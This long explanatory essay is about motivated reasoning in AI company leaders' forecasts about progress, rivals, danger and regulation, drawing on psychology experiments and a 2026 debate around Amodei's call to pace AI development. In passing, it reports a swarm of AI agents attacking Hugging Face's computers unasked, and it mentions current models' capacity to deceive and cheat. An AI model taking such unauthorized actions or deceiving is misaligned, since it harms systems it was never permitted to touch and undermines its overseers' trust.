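# Motivated reasoning in AI developers' forecasts about rivals, their own risks and regulation

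## What motivated reasoning is, and what AI company leaders stand to gain

Motivated reasoning is coming to believe something partly because one wants it to be true, while sincerely thinking that it follows from the evidence. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in people judging themselves, their habits or the people around them. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because much of what the public hears about the future of AI comes from the people who sell it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind run companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips those models need. All four publicly predict how fast AI will improve, and company leaders also make predictions about their competitors, the dangers of their own systems and the effects of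 proposed laws.

Such predictions are insider forecasts, made by people who can see unreleased models, internal data or plans. These people also have a conflict of interest, because they gain or lose depending on what their audience believes. Ignoring their forecasts means losing real information, but listeners who take them at face value may adopt a bias that neither they nor the speaker has noticed.

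### Kunda's account

The standard account of how wishes affect beliefs comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of several decades of experiments. Kunda counted any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning as a motive. She distinguished accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Most people now use "motivated reasoning" only for the directional kind.

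On Kunda's account, people with a directional goal search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, sometimes combine these into new theories, and accept the conclusion only if the resulting case looks good enough to persuade a neutral observer. They don't realize that they have recalled only part of what they know, and that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from earlier researchers. In an experiment by Kunda and two colleagues, people who had just learned that introversion helps a person succeed were faster to recall introverted episodes from their own lives, and slower to recall extraverted ones, than people who had learned the opposite.

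The evidence suggests that motivated reasoning has limits. In a classic study from 1959, people who had agreed to describe a dull task as very enjoyable later rated it at 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5, while people who had not been asked to do so rated it at about −0.45. Their opinions had shifted towards what they said, but not nearly as far. Kunda concluded that people believe what they want only to the extent that reason permits, so vague questions leave the most room. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with many possible meanings than on traits with one, and this tendency shrinks when a researcher supplies a definition. The same should hold for forecasts. "Artificial general intelligence" has no agreed test, so a leader who wants it to arrive soon can choose a definition that would be met sooner. Forecasts about the share of a company's code that AI writes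 leave less room for this, though someone still has to decide what counts as writing.

Paying close attention to the evidence does not prevent motivated reasoning. Kunda described an experiment in which people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They watched that person more closely and remembered more about them, but still rated them more favorably than the other two. Kunda thought they wanted their impression to be both accurate and pleasant. Similarly, an AI company insider could follow the data more carefully than anyone outside and still favor the conclusions they want.

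### Four things that look like it

When a forecast turns out to be wrong in a way that benefits the speaker, there are at least four possible explanations besides motivated reasoning. Commentators disagree about which of them applies to the heads of AI companies.

The speaker may be lying, which means stating a forecast they do not believe. A sincere believer could use the same words, so only a private record, such as an internal estimate or an email, can show whether the speaker is lying. Strategic silence is harder to detect because it involves no false statement. For example, a company misleads people when it publishes results only for the tests on which its model leads.

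New technology is hard to predict, so even people with nothing at stake will make wrong forecasts. A single wrong forecast is therefore almost no evidence of motivated reasoning. Over many forecasts, honest errors should sometimes favor the forecaster's interests and sometimes go against them.

Selection is the most troublesome of the four. People who already believed that AI would advance quickly were more likely to found AI companies, join them or invest in them. A poll of those companies' leaders would then find great confidence in fast progress even if none of them had engaged in motivated reasoning. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when critics pointed out that people might draw flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions fitted their prior beliefs. Causation can also run from belief to desire. Kunda cited a 1960 study in which people came to see an event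 as more desirable after the experimenter persuaded them that it was likely. A founder who starts out believing that powerful AI is coming may likewise come to want it, and an observer who meets that founder later may wrongly conclude that the desire came first.

### An experiment in which the role came first

To show that interest alone can shift a forecast, a researcher has to assign interests at random, so that prior beliefs cannot explain who has which interest. The economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Colin Camerer and the law professor Samuel Issacharoff did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995).

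They paired up students and gave each pair a lawsuit, adapted from a real case in Texas, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student played the motorcyclist (the plaintiff) and the other the driver (the defendant). Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and other case materials, and each knew the other had the same pages. A Texas judge had also read the file and set an award of $30,560, which the students did not learn until the end.

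Before bargaining, each student wrote down a fair settlement and a best guess at the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus. The other side never saw the guess, so inflating it didn't help in the negotiation. The pair then had thirty minutes to settle, making sealed offers every five minutes. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, and each round without a deal cost both sides $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied.

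The experimenters varied only the order of events. Half the students learned their role before reading the file, and the other half learned it only after reading the file and making their guesses. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor's (2006) lecture notes on the experiment, the reasoning was that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. In the group that learned its roles late, any gap between the guesses of future plaintiffs and future defendants could only be chance, because nobody had a side yet. In the group that knew from the start, plaintiffs predicted significantly higher awards than defendants did. Pairs in that group also took longer to settle and failed to settle more often than pairs in the other group.

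A follow-up study, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students, who all learned their roles before reading about the case. In the 26 pairs given no further instruction, plaintiffs' guesses of the award exceeded defendants' by an average of $21,783, about 70 percent of the actual award. The other 23 pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing, and their average gap was $4,676, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the list, 35 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 4 percent with it. In the team's earlier work, telling participants about the bias had no effect, and they expected their opponent to show it but thought themselves immune.

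Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory, with largely similar results. Early knowledge of roles again made settlements rarer, though the effect was substantially smaller. That result concerns whether biased beliefs cause bargaining to fail. For forecasting, it matters more whether taking a side biases beliefs in the first place, and other studies agree that it does. Spamann (2024) assigned law students at random to argue one side of a mock Supreme Court case and asked them who would win. More than 50 percent of those arguing for the petitioner, the party bringing the appeal, predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those arguing for the respondent. Students in the role of justices fell in between. A reminder to answer as a neutral observer made no detectable difference. Stark and Milyavsky, introducing their own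 study of 468 American law students, summarize earlier research as showing that lawyers and law students who take on a client's side are, on average, prone to overconfidence and to self-serving judgments of what is fair.

Students with a dollar at stake are in a very different position from a chief executive with billions, but Babcock and colleagues thought experience would not protect people, and pointed to signs of the same bias in trial lawyers and in negotiators of teachers' contracts. It is less clear how time in a role affects the bias. Spamann found a wider gap when students received their role thirty minutes before the argument than when they had it five days ahead, so the bias does not need long immersion, but we can't infer much from either figure about someone who has made the same case for a decade. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives a reason to expect the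 bias to last, which is that arguments a person makes in one role come to mind more easily afterwards. An auditor who has told a client how much the firm can help, for example, will more easily recall those reasons when judging whether the client will survive. Heads of AI companies move between similar roles, often within a day, when they pitch to investors and then tell a journalist or a legislature what they expect to happen.

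### What company leaders gain and lose

Unlike a plaintiff, who has a single interest, an AI company's leader speaks to several audiences who reward different forecasts. The companies' position in late 2026 has strengthened some of these interests. Anthropic plans to list its shares on the stock market, and OpenAI is heading for a listing too (VandeHei, 2026, *How to think about the AI gods*). OpenAI's valuation depends on what investors think it will earn in later years, which is itself a forecast about AI.

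The table lists the forecast that would help the speaker most with each audience. The entries are deduced from whether that audience funds, joins, buys from or regulates the company. No one has measured these incentives, and the table does not show that any leader has let them influence a forecast.

| Audience | Progress | Rivals | Danger | Regulation | Opposite pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Fast, with large revenue soon | Behind and unlikely to catch up | Under control | Light, or harder on competitors | A distant rival supports the share price; a close one is a reason to put in more money |
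| Customers | Useful and reliable now | Less capable or dependable | Low for the product on sale | No interruption to service | A far better model next year is a reason to put off buying |
| Recruits | Fast and historic | Close, and less careful | Serious, but this company can reduce it | The company's own position is the responsible one | Talk of grave danger attracts safety researchers and may repel other people |
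| Lawmakers | Fast when asking for contracts or electricity; slow when rules are near | Foreign rivals close behind | Low to avoid rules; high to get rules that competitors cannot meet | Ruinous if the company opposes a bill, cheap if it supports one | Progress and danger both pull two ways |
| The speaker's own conscience | Coming whoever builds it | Reckless | High enough to need a careful builder, low enough to keep building | The rules the speaker favors will work | The danger that justifies the company is also a reason to stop |

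Company leaders' incentives conflict most when they talk about danger. A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe may unsettle customers and give legislators grounds for a strict law, both of which cost the company money. The same warning suggests to investors that the product is powerful. It may also help bring about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they should restrain, for instance because only the largest firms can afford to comply. Reassurance pleases buyers and helps fend off rules, but it can drive away researchers who joined because they were worried about the dangers. So neither warning nor reassuring is self-serving in itself, and a critic who calls a statement self-serving has to identify its audience and occasion.

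The forecasts that benefit a company also depend on its position in the market. Nvidia sells to many competing developers, so it gains from almost any forecast that makes them want more chips, and it has less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to care which of them wins. American export controls stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to some buyers in China. It therefore has an interest in predicting that the controls will fail or will only help Chinese chipmakers, while an American developer that fears Chinese competition has an interest in predicting that they will work. Companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gain from forecasting that open release will be safe, while competitors that keep their models closed gain from forecasting that it will be unsafe.

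The table includes conscience because people can have moral as well as financial reasons to welcome a belief. VandeHei, drawing on the journalist Kevin Roose's book about the three laboratory heads, describes Amodei as believing that he is building something like the atomic bomb and must get there before reckless people do. By that account, Amodei once gave every new employee a history of the bomb's making, and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped to start the American bomb project and later tried to restrain the weapon's use. If this portrait is right, Amodei has a strong reason to believe both that powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does and that others would handle it worse, because the company would be harder to justify if either forecast were false. Both may be true. Conviction can also run against commercial advantage. In VandeHei's telling, Hassabis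 long doubted that simply scaling up models would work, while Altman and Amodei built their early leads on it.

Economists and lawyers have terms for ways a speaker can earn belief despite such interests. A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker's interests if the audience believes it. A costly signal is an act, such as giving up shares, that requires too great a sacrifice from someone who does not hold the belief it expresses. Cheap talk, by contrast, is a claim that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. The same sentence can fall into different categories depending on the audience. "Our next model may be dangerous" goes against a company's interest when said to a cautious corporate buyer, but much less so when said to a safety researcher the company hopes to hire.

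### How to score a forecast

The scorer first records the forecast's exact words, because a paraphrase tends to lose a "could" or a definition that determines whether the forecast was right. The scorer then notes the forecast's date, its deadline, and its resolution, which is the dated, checkable fact that settles whether it came true. Comparing the forecast with the resolution gives a signed error, which is the size and direction of the miss. The scorer also records the direction in which the forecaster's interests could bias the forecast.

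If a chief executive says in January that AI will handle all of the company's customer support by the end of December, and it does so at the end of the following August, the forecast was eight months too early. The variable *m* is the number of months by which a forecast was too early, and it is negative if the forecast was too late. The variable *d* is the direction of the speaker's interest: +1 if the speaker gained from people expecting the event sooner, −1 if the speaker gained from people expecting it later, and 0 if the speaker's interests cancel out or nobody can tell. The product *d* × *m* is positive when the error was in the direction of the speaker's interest and negative when it was in the opposite direction. If the executive was raising money that January, *d* is +1 and the product is +8. If she was telling a legislature that the technology was too immature to need rules, *d*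 is −1 and the product is −8.

If forecasters make only honest errors, this product should average close to zero over many forecasts, provided that the direction of interest varies from one forecast to the next. Often it stays the same. If a leader always gains from predicting an early date, a positive average may show only that AI moved more slowly than everyone expected, so the scorer needs forecasts on the same question from people with less at stake. Even a clear difference between the two groups would not show whether the cause was motivated reasoning, lying or selection.

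Some forecasts are hard to score this way. When a deadline has passed and the event still has not happened, the scorer can record only a minimum error, such as "at least eight months too early". Testing a speaker's probabilities requires many forecasts, because one year without a disaster does not refute a 10 percent chance of one. If the probabilities are accurate, about a tenth of the events to which the speaker gives a 10 percent chance should happen. A forecast with neither a deadline nor a checkable outcome gets no score.

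The scorer has to write down the direction of interest before looking up what happened because, as the table shows, almost any miss about danger will fit some interest. If the harm never came, the scorer can say the leader was advertising the product's power, and if it came sooner than forecast, that the leader was reassuring customers. A scorer who already knows the outcome can choose whichever explanation fits, and will feel objective while doing so. Kunda's review includes evidence that telling people they would have to justify their judgments made them less biased only if they heard it before they saw the evidence. An advance entry of zero has to stay zero, even when the outcome later makes one motive look obvious.

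The choice of which forecasts to score matters as much as how they are scored. Famous predictions are a biased sample because people tend to remember the bold ones that turned out spectacularly right or wrong. Suppose a leader mak 40 dated forecasts, of which 30 come true and 10 fail, and that 8 of the failures and 2 of the successes become famous. Someone who scores only the famous ten will report a failure rate of 80 percent, when the true rate is 25 percent. A company that lists only the successes can make the failure rate look lower than it is.

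The remedy is to decide which forecasts to score before reading them, for example every dated forecast in a leader's essays and testimony between two dates, and to include the dull ones. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026 but cannot fail until 2030 is over. A scorer who counts every forecast resolved so far will therefore count successes sooner than failures. A fair count includes only forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

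## Three ways to read what company leaders predict

Much of the recent argument about AI leaders' motives concerns *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that called on AI companies to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He thought a more capable swarm could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months.

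He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own staff, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

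Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX welcomed the plan. Others disagreed about how to interpret it. Some think leaders' forecasts serve their companies, some think the forecasts are sincere and well informed, and some think insiders understate the danger so they can continue the work. Dave Karpf, Scott Alexander and Yoshua Bengio each made one of these cases in the autumn of 2026, and none accused Amodei of lying.

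### Forecasts that serve the company

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes and rebuts several versions of the suspicion that company leaders warn about AI because it is good for business. One version is that talk of extinction advertises the product, since software powerful enough to kill everyone would presumably be useful to businesses. Another is that it draws press coverage away from problems such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which leaders stress the danger so that the government will trust a few large, well-connected companies with AI and ban everyone else. In all these versions the leaders are calculating, so their private views should be calmer than their public ones.

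Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offered a version that doesn't assume deliberate calculation. Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, though he doesn't give Altman or Musk the same credit. But he argues that commercial ambition comes first and warps good intentions in predictable ways, which is an accusation of motivated reasoning in the strict sense. When the essay appeared, Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei deplored. It was preparing to go public, talked of a potential market of $30 trillion and had just completed two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf wrote of Amodei, "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

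Karpf objected mostly to Amodei's proposed remedies. Amodei wants governments to require every company to do the kind of testing and auditing Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more. Karpf preferred a suggestion from Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency enforce rules more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products do. Anthropic would have no head start under that approach. He also doubted that outside evaluators could restrain a company without government force behind them.

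Some of Amodei's wording supports Karpf's view. He writes in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found something similar in a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had written. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judged the draft, a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company that operates nationwide has an obvious interest in replacing many state laws with one federal law. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with taking some bold positions to its own substantial disadvantage.

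Karpf's claim that the proposals all benefit Anthropic is harder to establish than it looks. Limiting how fast every company may improve its models would keep the leading company ahead, but barring companies from passing a certain level of capability until safety research catches up would stop the leader first and let the others close the gap. Amodei's phrase, limits on the "rate of unchecked AI progress", is closer to the first version, but a legislature could write either. Karpf's claim also makes it harder to explain why Altman and Musk welcomed the proposals, since people don't usually applaud rules that give a competitor an advantage. They may have thought that the rules would favor all the large companies over newcomers, that nothing would come of them, or that Amodei was right.

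Going public is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests, because Amodei has a theory on which commercial success serves safety. He calls it a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). On this theory, a company that succeeds while behaving responsibly attracts the best recruits, and competitors copy its practices to avoid losing recruits to it. The effect is stronger if the company leads the field. Someone who believed this could be terrified of AI and still want the money from a share sale. But the theory would justify almost any profitable step, so Anthropic's profitable steps can't be evidence that Amodei holds it for the right reasons.

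Karpf made one forecast that could prove wrong, that Anthropic will revise its proposals if they hinder the company. In November Amodei instead went further, outlining legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and listing voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward that goal. That counts somewhat against Karpf, but a commitment that forces Anthropic to delay a valuable product or give up its lead would be a better test. Amodei says the company has sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its lead at many points. Outsiders would need to know how much it gave up, and when, before they could treat those sacrifices as costly signals.

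### Forecasts that are sincere and informed

Alexander thinks this dispute is unusually easy to settle. He calls all the stories about a corporate plot "clearly false" and gives three arguments against them.

Alexander begins with experts outside the large companies, who he says are just as concerned as those who work there. His main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted the field to give safety research more priority. He adds Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award in 2018 for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Both began issuing public warnings in 2023.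 In October 2026 they joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The third winner of the award, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

This is good evidence that people can fear AI without having a financial stake in it, but it doesn't quite show that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as company researchers. To show that, someone would have to put the same question to a comparable sample of company researchers. A few alarming quotations from either side aren't enough. Hinton is also an imperfect example of an unaffiliated expert, since he worked at Google until 2023. And people outside the companies get much of their evidence from what the companies publish, so their agreement is less independent than it appears.

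Surveyed academics also have interests, so their answers are not a perfectly neutral baseline. Their grants and standing rise with the importance of their field, which gives them a reason to think the technology might end the world. But researchers who love the work also have a reason to think it harmless, and Bengio says this was true of him. Because these interests could bias answers in opposite directions, there is no obvious way to correct the survey for them.

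Alexander's second argument is that the leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In a 62-page record of that discussion, he argues about strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and other early advocates of AI safety. In July 2017, by then an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that its technical safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate.

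Alexander also relays a story from *The New Yorker*. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who showed OpenAI's executives how a coalition of laboratories, perhaps working with an international body, might prevent such a race. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to other questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembers correctly, the anecdote is evidence of Amodei's sincerity but not of Brockman's, so it doesn't show that AI leaders as a group are sincere.

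These records rule out the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell a product, but they don't show whether his beliefs have been biased since. The lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues relied on the idea that people find it hard to revise an unbiased estimate once they have made it. Amodei's general belief that AI is dangerous dates from before he had a stake, so Anthropic's interests probably did little to produce it. Those interests could have biased the more specific beliefs he formed later. In 2017 he hoped that companies would cooperate to avoid a race. After he co-founded a company that competes in one, he came to think that competition could itself make the industry safer. He may have learned this from experience, but it is also the belief that the head of such a company would most want to hold.

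The third argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", and recent events give this some support. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said in September he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, partly on the grounds that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity. A company that talked up danger to get gentle rules would have run a large risk of getting harsh ones.

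Investors reacted less badly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give to buyers of new shares, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". When the shares began trading on November 19, more than 100 protesters stood outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The market closed that day with Anthropic worth about $1.76 trillion, though its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. The warning evidently did not scare buyers away, but no one can tell from this whether it attracted any. Companies also list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

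A foolish plot is also still possible, because companies often adopt bad strategies. And "dumb" is a judgment about deliberate plans, while motivated reasoning involves no plan. This limits all three of Alexander's arguments, which work well against people who think the leaders are pretending, but Karpf already accepts that Amodei isn't. The two men could agree on every fact in Alexander's essay and still disagree about whether Anthropic's favorite remedies are the best ones.

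They are also better evidence that the leaders are sincere than that their forecasts are accurate. Many people with no shares in AI companies have the same worry, which is some reason to take it seriously. But someone can sincerely hold a view for thirteen years and be wrong the whole time, and a leader's access to unreleased models is useful to listeners only if it makes his forecasts better than theirs.

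### Insiders who understate the danger

Several of the people who think insiders play down the danger are former insiders. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

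His accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but went on anyway because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

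Some insiders publicly agreed with the researcher who resigned, which weakened the idea that insiders were hiding the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, treated this agreement as the difference from earlier resignations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei himself said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concluded that the disagreement "was never about the facts".

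If insiders are understating something, Bengio thinks it is their freedom to stop. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter published in October, Bengio (2026) rejects the two usual arguments for continuing: that China must not get to recursive self-improvement before the United States, and that each company is the only one that would use the technology morally. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had fallen into an "atmosphere of almost resignation", accepting that the race was happening and concentrating on making their own work as safe as they could. He had said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions.

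Bengio says that for years he minimized the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He calls this "the trap of motivated reasoning", and describes himself as "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He thought the danger was remote and that somebody else would fix it in time, which fits Kunda's finding that people bend their beliefs only as far as they can still defend them. His admission is more credible because it damages his reputation for judgment. But it is also a memory, and people who have changed their minds may be harder on their old reasoning than it deserved. He also has a stake in the debate now. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, and his letter asks researchers to leave the companies partly because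 projects like his need them.

People who give up money are harder to dismiss. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Alexander says refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, and thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon did. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Benton is moving to METR, which evaluates AI systems, and will therefore have a professional interest in companies accepting outside checks, though a much smaller one than a founder's interest in shares.

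Such sacrifices are evidence that these people mean what they say, but sincere people can be mistaken. The public also hears mainly from people whose worries came to outweigh their reasons for staying. A researcher who became less worried after three years at Anthropic would have little reason to resign, and newspapers would not report that she had stayed.

Benton's account also complicates the case against people who stay. Many former colleagues are "terrified" by what they are building, Benton writes, and Hubinger was working on these problems long before there was money in language models. These colleagues feel trapped because they think less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped. That may be true, but it is also a comfortable belief for people in Bengio's old position, and the colleagues' fear doesn't show whether it is true.

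Amodei gives similar reasons for continuing. In his November essay he writes that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and he believes AI can be built safely. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what safeguards developers install, how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. But according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks, so whether it would stop depends on its own judgment of whether safe AI is possible.

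This optimism is in tension with Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence. Both can be right, because Amodei is describing what good choices could achieve and Hubinger is describing what the company has achieved so far. But someone who hears only Amodei would be more reassured than someone who hears both, which is roughly the pattern Bengio would predict.

Amodei is most open to Bengio's criticism when he writes about the past. The idea of slowing AI goes back at least to an open letter in 2023, and he says it "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, or deceive and cheat to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine"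 of insight, so he thinks an extra year or two would now do a great deal of good.

This argument is reasonable when applied to laboratory research, although Amodei's own career weakens it. He dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, when models were far weaker than those of 2023, and he evidently thought that work had some use. The larger gap is that the argument leaves out uses for the time other than safety research. Hedley's 2017 presentation proposed a coalition of laboratories and an international body, which take years to build. A slowdown in 2023 might have left the world better prepared to do what Amodei is asking for now. It is unclear whether anyone would have used the time that way, or whether a slowdown could have happened at all.

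On Karpf's view, the timing is also suspicious. In 2023 Anthropic was a young company behind OpenAI, and a slowdown would have kept it there. By 2026 it was ahead. So Amodei came to favor slowing down at about the time a slowdown would have stopped hurting his company. But the models also became far more capable over those three years, and he cites that as his reason. The timing therefore does little to show whether evidence or self-interest changed his mind.

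Others infer what Anthropic believes from what it does. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique, CA23 (2026) argues that the company's "revealed strategy" is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do safety research before going further. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would leave hardly any time for the research, however sincerely Anthropic intended to do it. CA23 also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, as Amodei claims. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

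### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

The evidence so far has concerned a few famous people, but in August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to a large sample of American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while only 5 percent of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

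The two samples are not closely matched, but the differences between them could not produce a gap of 52 points. Park (2026) gives the details in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study. The 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the polling firm weighted their answers to resemble the population. The 1,334 staff answered an internal poll without weights. By Nolan's count Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees in November, so perhaps a quarter of them took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been keener to answer. The public could also reply "don't know", which between 12 and 21 percent did, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out. If they had counted everyone, the 39 percent would have been between 31 and 34 percent.

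Knowledge is one explanation for the gap. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do today, but Sacher and colleagues think they differ in their experience of using it. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's answers implied American economic growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. Beliefs about saved time contributed more to this difference than any others. The staff do use AI more than most people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

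That is real information about the future, but a company full of programmers that has redesigned its work around its own product is unusual. It may show where other workplaces are heading, or mostly what AI does for programmers. The agreement about the present is also some evidence against a simpler version of the knowledge explanation, in which staff are more optimistic because they have seen secret models. If that were so, one might expect them to rate today's AI more highly than the public does, unless they were thinking only of released products. The groups disagree when they extrapolate, which is the step where hope and prior belief can influence a forecast most.

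Selection probably also explains part of the gap, but the surveys can't show how much because nobody asked the staff what they believed before they joined.

People who own shares in the company may be biased, and Kunda's work suggests that a standard as loose as "Nobel-level" would allow that bias. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This doesn't fit a simple account of wishful thinking, because employees generally didn't tell themselves that their product would do everyone's work without putting anyone out of a job, though believing that would have let them feel good about it.

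When the polling firm repeated the survey in late September, the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent. People may have been slowly learning what insiders already knew, or they may have been influenced by two weeks of reading about Coxon and Amodei.

A better study would poll recruits on their first day and again a year later. If they arrive with the same expectations as everyone else at the company, selection explains most of the gap. If their forecasts rise after they join, the cause could be what they see at work or the shares they own. Comparing them with evaluators who have similar access but no shares would help to separate the two.

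### Does a motive explain anything?

An obvious objection to calling a forecast motivated is that a critic can find a motive for any forecast, not only for forecasts about danger. When Amodei supports a law, critics suspect regulatory capture, and if he opposed it they would suspect greed. They can also suspect people who resign of building a public career and people who stay of protecting the value of their shares. Karpf comes close to conceding the point when he says nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, because admirers will see responsible leadership in it and doubters will see salesmanship.

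A calculation shows what is wrong with choosing the motive afterwards. Suppose a critic decides in advance that a leader gains by making harm seem near, and so predicts that the leader's dated forecasts will mostly be too early. Say that a forecaster with this bias errs on the early side 80 percent of the time and an unbiased one 50 percent. If ten forecasts then fall due and eight were too early and two too late, the biased forecaster is about seven times as likely as the unbiased one to produce that record (0.8⁸ × 0.2² divided by 0.5¹⁰). The true figure would be lower, because one person's forecasts about one subject tend to miss in the same direction, but the record would still be some evidence of the bias.

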